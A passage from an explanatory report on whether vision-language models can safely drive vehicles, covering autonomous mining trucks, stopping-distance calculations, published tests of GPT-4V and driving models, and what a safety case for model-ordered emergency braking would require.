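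The system also has to protect people who work in the pit. The mining company Fortescue lets only specially fitted vehicles and trained staff into its autonomous zones. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a system with a "safety bubble" around other vehicles. If one of those vehicles loses contact with the network, driverless trucks nearby stop.

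*A Theoretical and Technical Framework for Roboticized Mining and Hauling* (Ge, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese design with roadside sensors, which can cover places that a truck's own sensors can't see. The design also includes a lidar-based detector for small objects, satellite navigation and a procedure for handling trucks that behave abnormally. None of these functions needs a language model. The paper reports that a demonstration fleet of 100 trucks reached 110% of the transport efficiency of a fleet with drivers.

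The number of autonomous mining trucks has grown fast, especially in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. China had 562 two years earlier, according to Mining Technology. The total includes trucks that are ready for autonomous operation but not yet used that way, so fewer than 5,684 run without drivers. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) gives a forecast of close to 5,000 trucks by 2030, which GlobalData's count already exceeds. Some autonomous trucks are much larger than those at Yimin. In April 2026, Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck, which carries 290 tonnes.

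Not every mine keeps driverless trucks apart from other traffic. *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Cooper, 2026) reports that at one coal mine in north-west China, 56 driverless trucks from the company CiDi shared the roads with roughly 500 human-driven vehicles. In a mine like that, judging other drivers' intentions matters almost as much as on a public road.

Singh also describes a simulation, based on US mine accident records, in which the probability of a collision on a morning shift was 20.9% for a fleet with human drivers and 1.7% for a fully autonomous one. The researchers had to assume how often autonomous trucks fail, so the result is weak evidence that they are twelve times as safe. The simulation does suggest that collision risk is highest at intersections.

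### Stopping a loaded truck

The stopping-distance formula for cars, d = v·t + v²/(2a), also applies to haul trucks, but the braking term is much larger. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* gives a speed of about 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) for an autonomous truck just before a collision. It gives no braking figure, so the distances below are based on an assumed deceleration of 2 m/s² for a loaded truck on level ground. A car on a dry road slows at about 7 m/s².

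Haul roads also climb out of a pit, and a truck going downhill has gravity working against its brakes. If s is the slope, the deceleration falls to roughly

a = a₀ − g·s

where a₀ is the deceleration on level ground and g is 9.8 m/s². On a 10% slope, 2 m/s² becomes 1.02 m/s², which almost doubles the braking distance.

These are the stopping distances from 40 km/h for the delays measured in cars. Nobody measured them on a haul truck, and they leave out the time the brakes take to act.

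| Delay | Car, level | Loaded truck, level | Loaded truck, 10% downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 m | 31 m | 61 m |
| 0.17 s (Alpamayo 2 Edge) | 11 m | 33 m | 62 m |
| 0.8 s (ReCogDrive) | 18 m | 40 m | 69 m |
| 4.9 s (GPT-6 Astra) | 63 m | 85 m | 115 m |
| 22.2 s (Claude Fable 5.1) | 255 m | 278 m | 307 m |

Cutting the delay from 0.8 to 0.17 seconds shortens the car's stopping distance by about 40%, but the truck's by only 18% on level ground and 10% downhill. Once the delay is under a second, a truck gains more from detecting the hazard further away than from faster software.

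In clear air, that may leave enough time for a slow model. If the truck detects a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead, the brakes must take effect within 6.2 seconds on level ground and 3.6 seconds downhill. Astra's typical delay of 4.9 seconds would be short enough on level ground but too long downhill. If dust limits the view to 50 metres, the deadline on level ground falls to 1.7 seconds, and downhill the truck can't stop in time even if the software reacts instantly.

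A mine can give its trucks more time to react by slowing them down. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a collision involving a loaded, human-driven truck that was travelling at about 20 km/h. At that speed, a truck with 50 metres of visibility on the 10% slope has 6.3 seconds before it must start braking. Astra also got round the cone course by driving very slowly. A mine can order its whole fleet to slow down in a dust storm, though it moves less ore that day.

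### The GPT-4V test of 2024

The fullest published test of a general-purpose model on scenes from mines is now more than two years old. In *GPT-4V Explorations*, Li (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4V selected photographs and short image sequences and judged its answers. Li worked at Waytous, a Beijing company that develops driverless systems for mines. Li's premise is that conventional software is poor at interpreting other vehicles' intentions and at deciding quickly in emergencies.

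| Subject | What GPT-4V got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | Where they were relative to the vehicle | Identified car doors as people in some images |
| Vehicles | The position and distance of those it detected | Missed distant vehicles, miscounted mining trucks and listed vehicles that weren't there |
| Road edges | Ore piles and vegetation as boundaries | Classified a dirt road as asphalt and missed ore piles in a cluttered area |
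| Excavators | The machine and its arm | How the arm was moving |
| Signs | Usually their number and position | Often their meaning, including "no overtaking" and "keep your distance" |

The sign errors are worrying because some concern speed. One electronic sign showed the speed limit, 40, and the vehicle's own speed, 33. GPT-4V read both numbers but didn't explain what they meant, though it did recognise a limit of 40 on another sign. It also misread some Chinese characters as numbers.

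Many of the errors about movement came from the design of the test. Li showed GPT-4V single photographs and asked how fast things were moving, and it labelled moving trucks and a moving crane as stationary. In one answer it described an excavator's arm as actively digging, then gave its speed as "stationary". A better answer would have been that a still image can't show speed. GPT-4V did sometimes use the dust behind a truck as a clue, as a person would, and Li considered most of its judgements of speed and direction accurate.

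Sequences of images helped only partly. In one, GPT-4V described the camera vehicle as moving slowly when it was standing still and other vehicles were moving. In another, on a snowy bend, it correctly identified the snow and the left turn but described the vehicle as past the bend while it was still turning.

### Emergencies without a deadline

Li's tests of "emergency and extreme events" used images with strong glare at night and images of a large excavator with no visible road around it. In the glare, GPT-4V advised slowing down, keeping a safe distance and being ready to stop. At the excavator, it advised driving around slowly or asking site staff for directions, but gave no clear route. The advice was sensible, but neither test involved a person running in front of the vehicle or limited the model's response time. GPT-4o later gave similarly reasonable advice about black images, so such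 answers are weak evidence of how well a model understands a scene.

Li then gave GPT-4V five driving tasks, with instructions for a sequence of images. Li found no significant errors in the U-turn and parking tasks. On the way out of a pit, the model followed the tyre tracks to the right for three images, then wrongly chose left. When merging onto a main road, it described the moving vehicle as stationary and advised accelerating, but it also suggested sounding the horn where a mound blocked the view.

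When the prompt told GPT-4V to overtake a construction vehicle, it checked the opposite lane, pulled out, accelerated and returned to its lane. In a separate sequence, where it had to interpret the scene itself, it recognised an overtaking situation but advised slowing down, whereas Li expected it to accelerate. Slowing down can be reasonable if the driver hasn't yet drawn level and can still drop back, but a truck that slows down alongside another vehicle spends longer in the oncoming lane.

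All of these tests were open-loop, so the smooth overtake shows only that the model could describe the steps of a manoeuvre that someone else carried out.

In the abstract, Li writes that the results demonstrate GPT-4V's "potential as a reliable agent" for driving in mines. This is a modest claim, but reliability depends on how often a system fails, and Li reports no error rates. The paper also gives no response times and does not compare GPT-4V with a conventional system, although Li writes that GPT-4V distinguished lanes on unmarked roads better than most segmentation software. The paper presents a few dozen selected examples, many of them with mistakes. Even 40 faultless examples would have been weak evidence, since a model that fails 5% of the time would handle 40 cases correctly about one time in eight.

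Li's own assessments also conflict. In the section on signs, Li calls GPT-4V's performance "unacceptable" and warns that such errors can be fatal, but the conclusion includes road signs among the things it "excelled" at recognising. In the last paragraph, Li says more cautiously that safe operation depends on fixing the problems with vehicles and moving scenes. The paper is a useful early list of mistakes to test for, though today's frontier models may well avoid many of them.

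### Later tests

Later research has done little to fill the gap. *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models for Perception in Open-Pit Mining Driving* (2025), a six-page conference paper, covers perception, which is only one part of driving.

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues built a more systematic test for unstructured scenes and used it on seven open models. Each scene has six camera views and data on the vehicle's state, and they added twenty kinds of image fault, covering light, weather, broken sensors and blocked views. Multiple-choice questions about planning count for more than the others, based on a ranking by experts, and a language model grades the written answers. This test could show which faults harm the models' answers most, which Li's selected images can't show.

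However, the scenes come from Impromptu VLA rather than from mines. Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025) assembled this collection of more than 80,000 clips from eight public driving data sets. A rural road without markings somewhat resembles a haul road, but it has no 290-tonne trucks or excavator arms. Training on such clips doesn't guarantee good driving either. A model from the same project crashed in most of the dangerous scenarios in which He and colleagues tested it.

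Snow is one mine hazard that researchers have tested on ordinary roads. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather*, Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues (2026) found that models recognised winter weather with 97 to 99% accuracy but accidents with only 51 to 79%. GPT-4V similarly identified the weather on the snowy bend but got the vehicle's position wrong.

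Some researchers have also proposed models for mines and building sites. *Embodied Intelligence in Mining*, a 2024 journal article, discusses multimodal language models for driving in mines. *Vision-Language Modeling for Natural-Language Wheel Loader Assistance in Unstructured Construction Environments* (Manas, 2026) is a system description for a wheel loader that an operator would direct in ordinary language. There still seems to be no published closed-loop test in which a vision-language model, general-purpose or driving-trained, drives a haul truck.

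### Watching a site and dispatching trucks

Mines can use vision-language models without letting them drive. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MonitorVLM*, trained a Qwen model to search surveillance videos for violations of 40 safety rules. It looks at three images taken a second apart and lists the rules that workers have broken. These are its results next to those of a large Qwen model without the extra training:

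| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MonitorVLM | 93.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, untrained | 73.3% | 61.1% |

The untrained model missed almost four in ten violations. A larger Qwen model wrote the first version of the labels, and safety experts had to correct 31% of its answers, including one that described a worker who was smoking as using a phone.

MonitorVLM is also slow. Wu and colleagues report that filtering out irrelevant rules saves an average of 2.8 seconds, or 13.7% of the processing time, which implies that an answer still takes about 17 or 18 seconds. That is acceptable for a supervisor reviewing yesterday's video, but a truck at 40 km/h would travel almost 200 metres in that time. *Elevating safety and efficiency in mining with Vision AI* (Zhan, Zahid and Moodley, 2026) describes systems that aim for real-time warnings from site cameras, including some at open-pit loading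 areas, but these systems don't steer the trucks either.

Dispatch is another separate job. Albert Hu, who runs CiDi, told Cooper that a self-driving car only has to make a good decision for itself, whereas a mine needs a good decision for the whole fleet. If one truck breaks down, the software has to decide which trucks wait, which go round and which take another road. If the trucks are electric, it also has to decide when each one charges. These decisions usually allow more time than an emergency stop, and the main harm from a late one is lost production. But a bad dispatch decision can still put two vehicles on a collision course, so a language model in the control room would need checks as well.

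### Who has to prove that it is safe?

Safety rules for mines are separate from those for road vehicles. The international standard ISO 17757 covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining. Western Australia published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, which was under review when Australia's Mining Monthly described it. Under the code, operators should identify the hazards at their site and control them, if possible by separating driverless trucks from vehicles with people in them.

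Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in the state, defended this flexible approach because it lets the technology keep developing. Queensland law likewise makes mine operators responsible for managing the risks, and the regulator audits their procedures. The Mining and Energy Union wants the state to update its law for autonomous machines, with clear rules on starting them safely.

Under rules of this kind, a mine may not need a new law before it tries a vision-language model, but it has to show how it controls the risks. The Western Australian code also ranks measures that remove a hazard above those that depend on people following procedures. Keeping people out of the trucks' area is more dependable than relying on a model to recognise them. Recognition matters most when people have to enter that area, for example to repair a truck.

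### Would better scene understanding have prevented the collisions?

In the collision described in report No. 226, a controller directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection was in the control system but hadn't been marked on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck's route. When the truck turned across the cart's path, the driver tried to avoid it, but the vehicles collided and the driver suffered minor injuries. The truck had detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't stop in time.

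The intersection had no sign for a language model to read. A model that answered quickly enough might have recognised earlier that the cart was going to carry straight on. But the mine already had the truck's planned route and a display in the cart to show it. Marking the intersection and making sure the driver knew the truck's route would have been simpler.

Two autonomous trucks collided at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia in March 2019. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* reports that the cause was apparently the road conditions, not a control system fault. A model that recognised a slippery surface could perhaps have sent the fleet an advisory to slow down. This is a more promising use than emergency braking, because road conditions usually change over minutes or hours. The state regulator responded with a statement, published by Fully Loaded, that stressed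 the need for competent control-room operators and checks of local conditions.

Human drivers have similar accidents. In February 2025, a driver at the Mt Arthur coal mine reversed a haul truck into an excavator's cab without confirmed radio contact, according to NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with excavator*. The same regulator's investigation, *Near collision between haul truck and light vehicle at Maules Creek Mine* (2023), found numerous blind spots around the cabs and noted that a driver hadn't used the emergency brake. Extra cameras could cover blind spots with or without a language model to process the images.

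The strongest argument for scene understanding comes from an incident with stationary trucks, described in report No. 286. After a communications trailer failed, two autonomous trucks stopped, only because other vehicles nearby had lost contact with the network. Staff assumed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and sent two operators to drive them away. When somebody switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, its safety bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

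WorkSafe WA lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board among the contributing causes. The operators had also missed the lights that showed which mode the trucks were in. WorkSafe WA's recommendations include more robust communications and clearly defined safe states in which people may approach a truck.

In August 2023, communications failed at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, and an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage.

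In both incidents, a model could have checked the cameras before the truck moved off. The check can take five seconds, since a stopped truck loses little time by waiting. It would need cameras that cover the ladder and the area behind the truck, though a simpler proximity sensor might also work. A model that mistakes car doors for people would delay trucks unnecessarily. But if the model could only keep a truck stopped and never clear one to move, a person it missed would be in no more danger than today, unless workers started to rely on the check and stopped looking at the lights.

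## Does adding a language model improve a driving system?

The fairest test would be to build the same driving system with and without a language model, train both versions on the same data and test them on the same routes. Most published studies compare complete systems instead, so a difference in score can have several causes.

### A small policy ahead of two Alpamayo models

In November 2026, the research organisation KE:SAI released an end-to-end driving policy with 68 million parameters and no language model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the policy scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own driving simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 is almost 150 times as large as KE:SAI's policy.

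| | KE:SAI's policy | Alpamayo 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Two from the front camera, one second apart | Four from each of four cameras |
| Driving data for training | About 1,800 hours, all public | 80,000 hours, not public |

About 1,650 of the 1,800 hours come from a data set that NVIDIA itself published, with recordings from 25 countries. Training took less than a day on eight data-centre chips.

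KE:SAI attributes much of the result to preventing shortcuts, such as holding the current speed or steering towards the next navigation point without looking at the road. So the network first learned only to perceive the scene. It received the car's speed in a second stage and up to three navigation points in a third. The training software removed each point with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples (0.91³) had no navigation points, and the network had to work out where to drive from the images.

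AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded streets. NVIDIA launched it with roughly 900 scenes of 20 seconds each. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the public challenge that uses AlpaSim measures how long a policy drives without causing an incident, such as a collision or leaving the road.

The result shows that a policy doesn't need a language model to outscore two well-known models that have one. But the language model may not be why Alpamayo scored lower, because the systems also differ in their data, inputs and training. About seven hours of KE:SAI's training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped it there. The main argument for language models is that they could help in strange situations, and short scenes from recorded streets contain few of those. The comparison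 also covers only the older Alpamayo models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, from August 2026, lists a newer one, Alpamayo 2 Super, which developers can also run in AlpaSim.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. KE:SAI organises the AlpaSim challenge with NVIDIA and a Hong Kong research group, according to its *Making Progress Measurable* (2026).

*alpamayo distillation*, a developer's page for a smaller model derived from Alpamayo 1.5, reports a separate AlpaSim test, a single run on 32 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 24 of them and caused a collision in three. With the FlashDrive speed-up, it passed only 20. FlashDrive had hardly changed the model's open-loop path errors, so it may cause problems that appear only when the model's decisions affect what happens next. The four-scene difference could also be chance, and the developer has a competing model to promote. The run didn't include KE:SAI's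 policy, so these figures can't be compared with its score.

### Scores on a shared test

NAVSIM, another common test, simulates a planned path for a few seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. Its harder version, navhard, adds simulated scenes in which the car has already drifted away from what the human driver did. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores. The one vision-language-action model with a navhard score got 50.9 out of 100. Camera-based planners in the paper's end-to-end group, which don't reason in language, got between 48.1 and 56.3. Some of these scores come from different versions of the scoring software, so small gaps mean little, but the scores show no clear lead for language models.

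*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, one of the planners without a language model, as deliberately simple. DrivoR compresses each camera's image into a few tokens, proposes several paths and scores them. It got 48.3 in its original form and 54.6 after training on additional simulated scenes.

*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) describes another planner, which scored 51.5 without ever copying a human driver's path. A teacher model learned to drive by trial and error in simulated traffic, and a camera-based student model then learned to copy the teacher. The student's vision component learned partly from SigLIP 2, an image model trained on pictures paired with text, so a car can benefit from language data without running a language model.

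A test called Fail2Drive gives little support to the expectation that language models help driving systems handle rare scenes. It pairs familiar simulated routes with versions that contain unfamiliar objects or situations. The summary of Andreas Geiger's September 2026 lecture, in KE:SAI's *Talks*, reports a large drop in performance on the unfamiliar versions for both SimLingo, which has a language model, and TransFuser++, which doesn't. The systems' failures included ignoring obstacles. SimLingo's language model evidently didn't give it a general understanding of things that block a road.

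### Results in favour of language models

General-purpose models show their clearest advantage at traffic lights. In *Towards Efficient and Robust Embodied Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, a study for Louisiana's transport department, Wang (2026) asked GPT-4o whether to stop, go or take caution in 240 images. The conventional alternative used a trained detector to find the light, a small network to classify its colour and fixed rules to choose the action.

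| Images | Number | GPT-4o correct | Detector and rules correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US streets | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Chinese streets | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| Simulated town where the detector was trained | 40 | 17 | 40 |
| Two other simulated towns | 80 | 65 | 6 |
| Indoor model of a junction | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 193 | 78 |

GPT-4o coped far better than the detector with unfamiliar places, as advocates would predict. But the detector was trained on only 323 images of one simulated town, and no carmaker would install one with so little training. Its scores of zero on the indoor images and one of the simulated towns also look wrong. Under the study's rules, a system that finds no light should choose caution, which is the right answer for yellow. The detector apparently never found a usable light in either set, so it should have got all 14 yellow images in each right. That would raise its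 total from 78 to at least 106, still far below GPT-4o's 193.

GPT-4o took an average of 3.27 seconds per image, and the conventional system took 0.07. Wang considers the longer time tolerable because cars usually stop at junctions. But a car approaching a light at 50 km/h travels 45 metres in 3.27 seconds, so the delay matters if the light has just changed.

Among models trained for driving, *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test. It starts with a learned planner and adds one component at a time. The planner worked from exact maps and positions rather than camera images, and drove in a closed loop on nuPlan scenes chosen for their difficulty. It scored 68.9 just before the language model was added. A language model with 600 million parameters, trained on questions about driving, raised the score to 69.8, and training on descriptions of the car's own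 manoeuvres raised it to 70.8. Language therefore added about two points, compared with almost nine from an earlier step that gave the planner information about stationary objects such as cones and barriers.

A planner based on fixed rules did better than either version. The researchers improved an older rule-based planner, mainly by letting it change lanes and search for a new route at every step, and it scored 80.5 without a learned planner. On InterPlan, which tests unusual situations such as blocked lanes, the rules scored 72, the language planner 40 and the two combined 74. The language planner may have helped a little, but many scenes that researchers call hard seem to require better manoeuvring more than better understanding.

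### Thinking slowly and steering fast

If a language model's output is useful but takes too long to produce, a developer can run the model in the background. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies this fast-slow design to LMDrive, a driving-trained model that contains a 7-billion-parameter language model. LMDrive normally reprocesses its whole visual history for each decision. That takes too long for a simulator that advances in 50-millisecond steps, so LMDrive computes a new command at every other step and repeats the previous one in between.

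The new design stores work that LMDrive would otherwise repeat. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes two vectors, a key and a value, which help later tokens find relevant information. Li and colleagues keep these vectors in memory. Every 0.2 seconds, the slow model adds four tokens that summarise the newest images. A small action network with 337 million parameters runs at every step and looks up information in both the stored vectors and its own:

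Attention(Q, [K_slow; K_fast], [V_slow; V_fast])

Here Q holds the action network's queries, K and V are the keys and values, and the square brackets join the two sets. The action network also receives the current images, the car's speed, its own previous plan and the next navigation point. It then computes five waypoints in one pass.

The stored context is usually slightly out of date. To prepare the action network for this, the researchers hid a random number of the most recent frames from the stored context during training, while still showing the network the current frame. The network had to learn which parts of the old context it could still use. This lowered its average waypoint error from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres, even in a test with fresh context.

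These are the closed-loop results on 32 short routes in CARLA:

| | Original LMDrive | Action network at every second step | Action network at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the route completed | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Infraction score (1 is best) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Departures from the route per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |

The new version completed much more of its route than the original, but its collisions with vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre driven. Per kilometre of planned route, the increase was larger, from roughly 1.2 to 10.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the car got as far as traffic that the original never reached and that the action network hadn't learned to handle. On routes of several kilometres in another town, the new version completed 85% of the distance but committed so many violations that its driving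 score was 3.0, half that of the original, which had barely moved.

The second and third columns use the same action network, so comparing them isolates the effect of making a fresh decision at every step. Deciding that often got the car further and reduced red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre, but left the overall driving score about the same.

All three versions contain the same language model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helps. It does show that a developer can keep a language model in the system without making every steering command wait for it. However, the simulator paused while the software worked, and the complete step took 58 milliseconds, slightly too long for 20 decisions a second in real time.

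### Letting the model set the safety margins

A language model can also be limited to adjusting the limits within which conventional software makes every driving decision. In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters examines the front-camera image every two seconds and chooses labels for the road surface, the weather, the time of day and the amount of artificial light. A fixed table converts the labels into two numbers, the tyre grip μ and a visibility score. A conventional controller then plans the car's motion 20 times a second within limits that depend on these numbers.

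Braking and steering share the available grip:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μ·g

where a_x is the acceleration from braking or speeding up, a_y the sideways acceleration in a bend, and g is 9.8 m/s². A car that uses all its grip for braking has none left for steering. The researchers set μ to 0.8 for a dry road and 0.2 for snow. From 50 km/h, that lengthens the braking distance from 12 to 49 metres, and it halves the highest speed at which the car can take a given bend. Poor visibility makes the controller keep a longer distance to the car ahead.

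In the hardest CARLA test, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop. These are the shares of runs in which the following car stopped safely and stayed in its lane:

| Controller | Dry, daylight | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller without the safety limits | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Language model adjusts desired speed and distance | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Safety limits fixed for a dry road | 100% | 94% | 50% |
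| Language model sets the safety limits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the limits adapt, so adapting them clearly helps, at least in simulation. On snow without a car ahead, it raised the success rate from 33% to 100%, mainly by slowing the car before bends.

The software accepts only labels from a fixed list, so the model can't invent a manoeuvre. But the formal safety guarantee holds only if the labels are right. If the model labels snow as dry, the controller will assume four times the real grip and behave like the version with fixed limits. The model got all four labels right in 42.5% of the test images before extra training, and in 98.3% after training on images from the same simulator. Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary image classifier trained on the same labels, which might work as well and run faster.

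### Showing the model what will happen

Language models are poor at working out how objects move, but ordinary software does it well. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) therefore leaves that task to software and uses Jev for the driving decisions. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each one, without generating text. Every half-second, Jev chose whether to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

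In the basic version, Jev received a description of the scene with positions and speeds. In the new version, a second language model predicted how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds after each possible action. Ordinary code turned these predictions into short statements, for example that moving left would cause a collision within 1.5 seconds. Jev then considered the actions that looked safe and chose the one that best matched the passenger's request.

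In 500 simulated drives through a motorway merge, adding a language model's predictions of how other vehicles would move reduced collisions from 26.0% of drives to 2.4%. Simply assuming that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction reduced collisions to 2.8%, a difference of two crashes. In traffic replayed from recordings of American motorways, the simple assumption did slightly better than the language model, with collisions in 1.8% of drives compared with 2.8%. Without any predictions, the figure was 48.2%.

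The learned predictions were more useful when the passenger asked the car to stop. On a simulated roundabout, simple prediction assumed the car behind wouldn't brake, so it treated slowing down as dangerous 87% of the time. The car took 8.3 seconds to stop with simple prediction and 2.2 seconds with the learned predictions.

The large fall in collisions comes from giving the model information that a conventional planner computes anyway. Qu and colleagues don't report a version in which a simple rule picks the safe action, so it's unclear how much Jev contributes to safety. Its more distinctive contribution was understanding passengers. In a test set, it blocked all 23 unsafe requests, such as tailgating, and none of the 105 safe ones. The simulation also made the task easier by giving the system exact positions instead of camera images and by waiting for each decision, although a decision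 took only about 0.25 seconds.

### Where language enters the planner

The same kind of model can help or harm depending on how the rest of the system uses its output. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) tried three arrangements.

In one experiment, researchers used CLIP to compare each dashcam image with phrases such as "a driving hazard on the road". When the software required both a general hazard phrase and a more specific one to match, it raised an alert in 92% of the videos with a hazard and 30% of the normal ones. Such alerts could help draw attention to unusual scenes, but they would be a poor reason to brake. Performance also depended heavily on wording. For roadworks, replacing one sensible pair of phrases with another cut the score from 0.56 to 0.31.

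In the second, they fed whole-scene summaries from CLIP and another image model directly into a path planner. The planner's average error over three seconds rose from 1.4 to 2.0 metres, and its agreement with human ratings fell in every type of scene reported. Such a summary may record that there are roadworks but doesn't preserve the positions of the cones.

The third arrangement gave a planner instructions like those a passenger might give a taxi driver. After the researchers removed about 20 extreme scenes, the average path error was 2.88 metres without instructions and 2.93 with an average instruction. Choosing the best instruction for each scene reduced it to 2.73, but a car can't know in advance which wording will work best. With the extreme scenes included, the average error was 6,201 metres without instructions, because a few paths went very far off the road, and 79 metres with them.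 People wrote the instructions after seeing what the human driver did, so a request to stop at the kerb partly revealed what the driver had done.

Jain and colleagues tested more carefully whether correct facts from a language model improve a planner. They left an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged. A separate model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, listed facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A rule removed any proposed path that contradicted these facts.

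On navhard, this fact check raised the score from 41.2 to 43.6. But any change to a weak planner's choice might help, so the researchers also tested switching to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without using any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. With perfect facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval was entirely above zero. Accurate facts can therefore help, but the model's own facts contained too many errors to show a clear benefit. It missed about a third of red lights in real images.

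Feeding the same facts into two trained networks brought no detectable gain. Two additions that didn't use language, a network that scored candidate paths and another that kept consecutive plans consistent, raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8. Then limiting the car to the language model's output for free distance added 0.3 points on navhard but lowered the score on the ordinary NAVSIM test by 2.0, mostly because the car held back where it could have driven on safely.

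That limit improved results by 3.7 points in ordinary NAVSIM scenes where the original planner had failed. But facts taken from the wrong scene helped about as much, which suggests that the gain came simply from stopping earlier. The researchers found no extra benefit in rare types of scene. The language model's estimate of free distance was accurate to within 2 metres in about half of the rare groups and nine out of ten common ones, so it was less accurate in the rare scenes, where advocates most want its help.

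### One emergency in a fast-slow car

The following example shows what the fast part has to do alone. A car with Li and colleagues' design is travelling at 50 km/h when the woman steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. The camera has just taken a picture without her, and the slow model has just updated its context. The times below assume that a complete step takes 58 milliseconds, as measured on a desktop graphics card, that the brakes need 0.2 seconds, and that the action network reacts correctly to the first image of her.

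| Time after she steps out | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 s | 0.8 m | The camera takes the first image that shows her |
| 0.12 s | 1.7 m | The action network's new path reaches the controller |
| 0.25 s | 3.5 m | The slow model's stored context includes her for the first time |
| 0.32 s | 4.4 m | The brakes take effect |
| 2.3 s | 18 m | The car stops about 7 m short of her |

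The system has to decide to brake before the language model has processed any image of the person in the lane. Without its help, the fast part has to find her in the current image, estimate where she is going and choose braking over swerving, while ignoring stored context that still describes an empty lane. Training on old context prepares the fast part for this only if the training data contain enough sudden hazards. A network that hits 11 vehicles per kilometre has not learned to handle such hazards reliably.

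Even if the action network reacted only after the slow model had added her to the stored context, the car would stop about 3 metres short of her, because this slow model updates quickly and writes no text. A model like the one in VLM-CASE, which takes 1.2 seconds to answer and starts every two seconds, could need more than three seconds to add her, and by then the car would have stopped or hit her.

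The slower language model can help more before a pedestrian appears. If it recognises a residential street with parked vans and lowers the speed to 30 km/h, the car stops in less than 8 metres instead of 18 with the same reaction time. The model can also help after the car has stopped, when there is time to work out whether the pedestrian is crossing or waving the car on.

### What companies say about its role

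Waymo's robotaxis use a language model to flag unusual situations and a separate component to react quickly. NVIDIA recommends Alpamayo 1.5 for training smaller models, although its Alpamayo 2 Edge is meant to plan the path in the vehicle itself. Wayve describes its system as a single network, but that description doesn't show how much of the driving, if any, depends on language.

These companies' choices show that they find language models useful somewhere in development or driving, but not how much safer the cars are as a result. An operator could measure part of the effect on safety by replaying its fleet's difficult moments with the language model switched off and counting how often the car would have done something worse.

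## What evidence would justify trusting one?

Replaying a fleet's difficult moments would produce one piece of evidence about one system. A developer who wants a vision-language model to make safety decisions needs many such pieces and an explanation of why they are enough, which engineers call a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

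### A short safety case for emergency braking

Suppose a developer wants an onboard vision-language model to be able to order hard braking. The operational design domain is mapped streets in one city, with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow or thick fog. The claim has two parts:

- When a person enters the car's path and braking could still prevent a collision, the car fails to stop in time in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.
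- The car makes fewer than one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 hours of driving.

Each part alone would be easy to satisfy, because a parked car meets the first and a model that never brakes meets the second. The developer also has to define in advance when braking "could still prevent" a collision, using the stopping-distance formula and a fixed reaction time. Otherwise it could call every collision unavoidable afterwards.

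The next step is to list what could go wrong and what evidence would rule it out.

| Hazard | Evidence needed | Gap in the published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a person | About 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure | The van test with ReCogDrive had five runs with a dummy per version |
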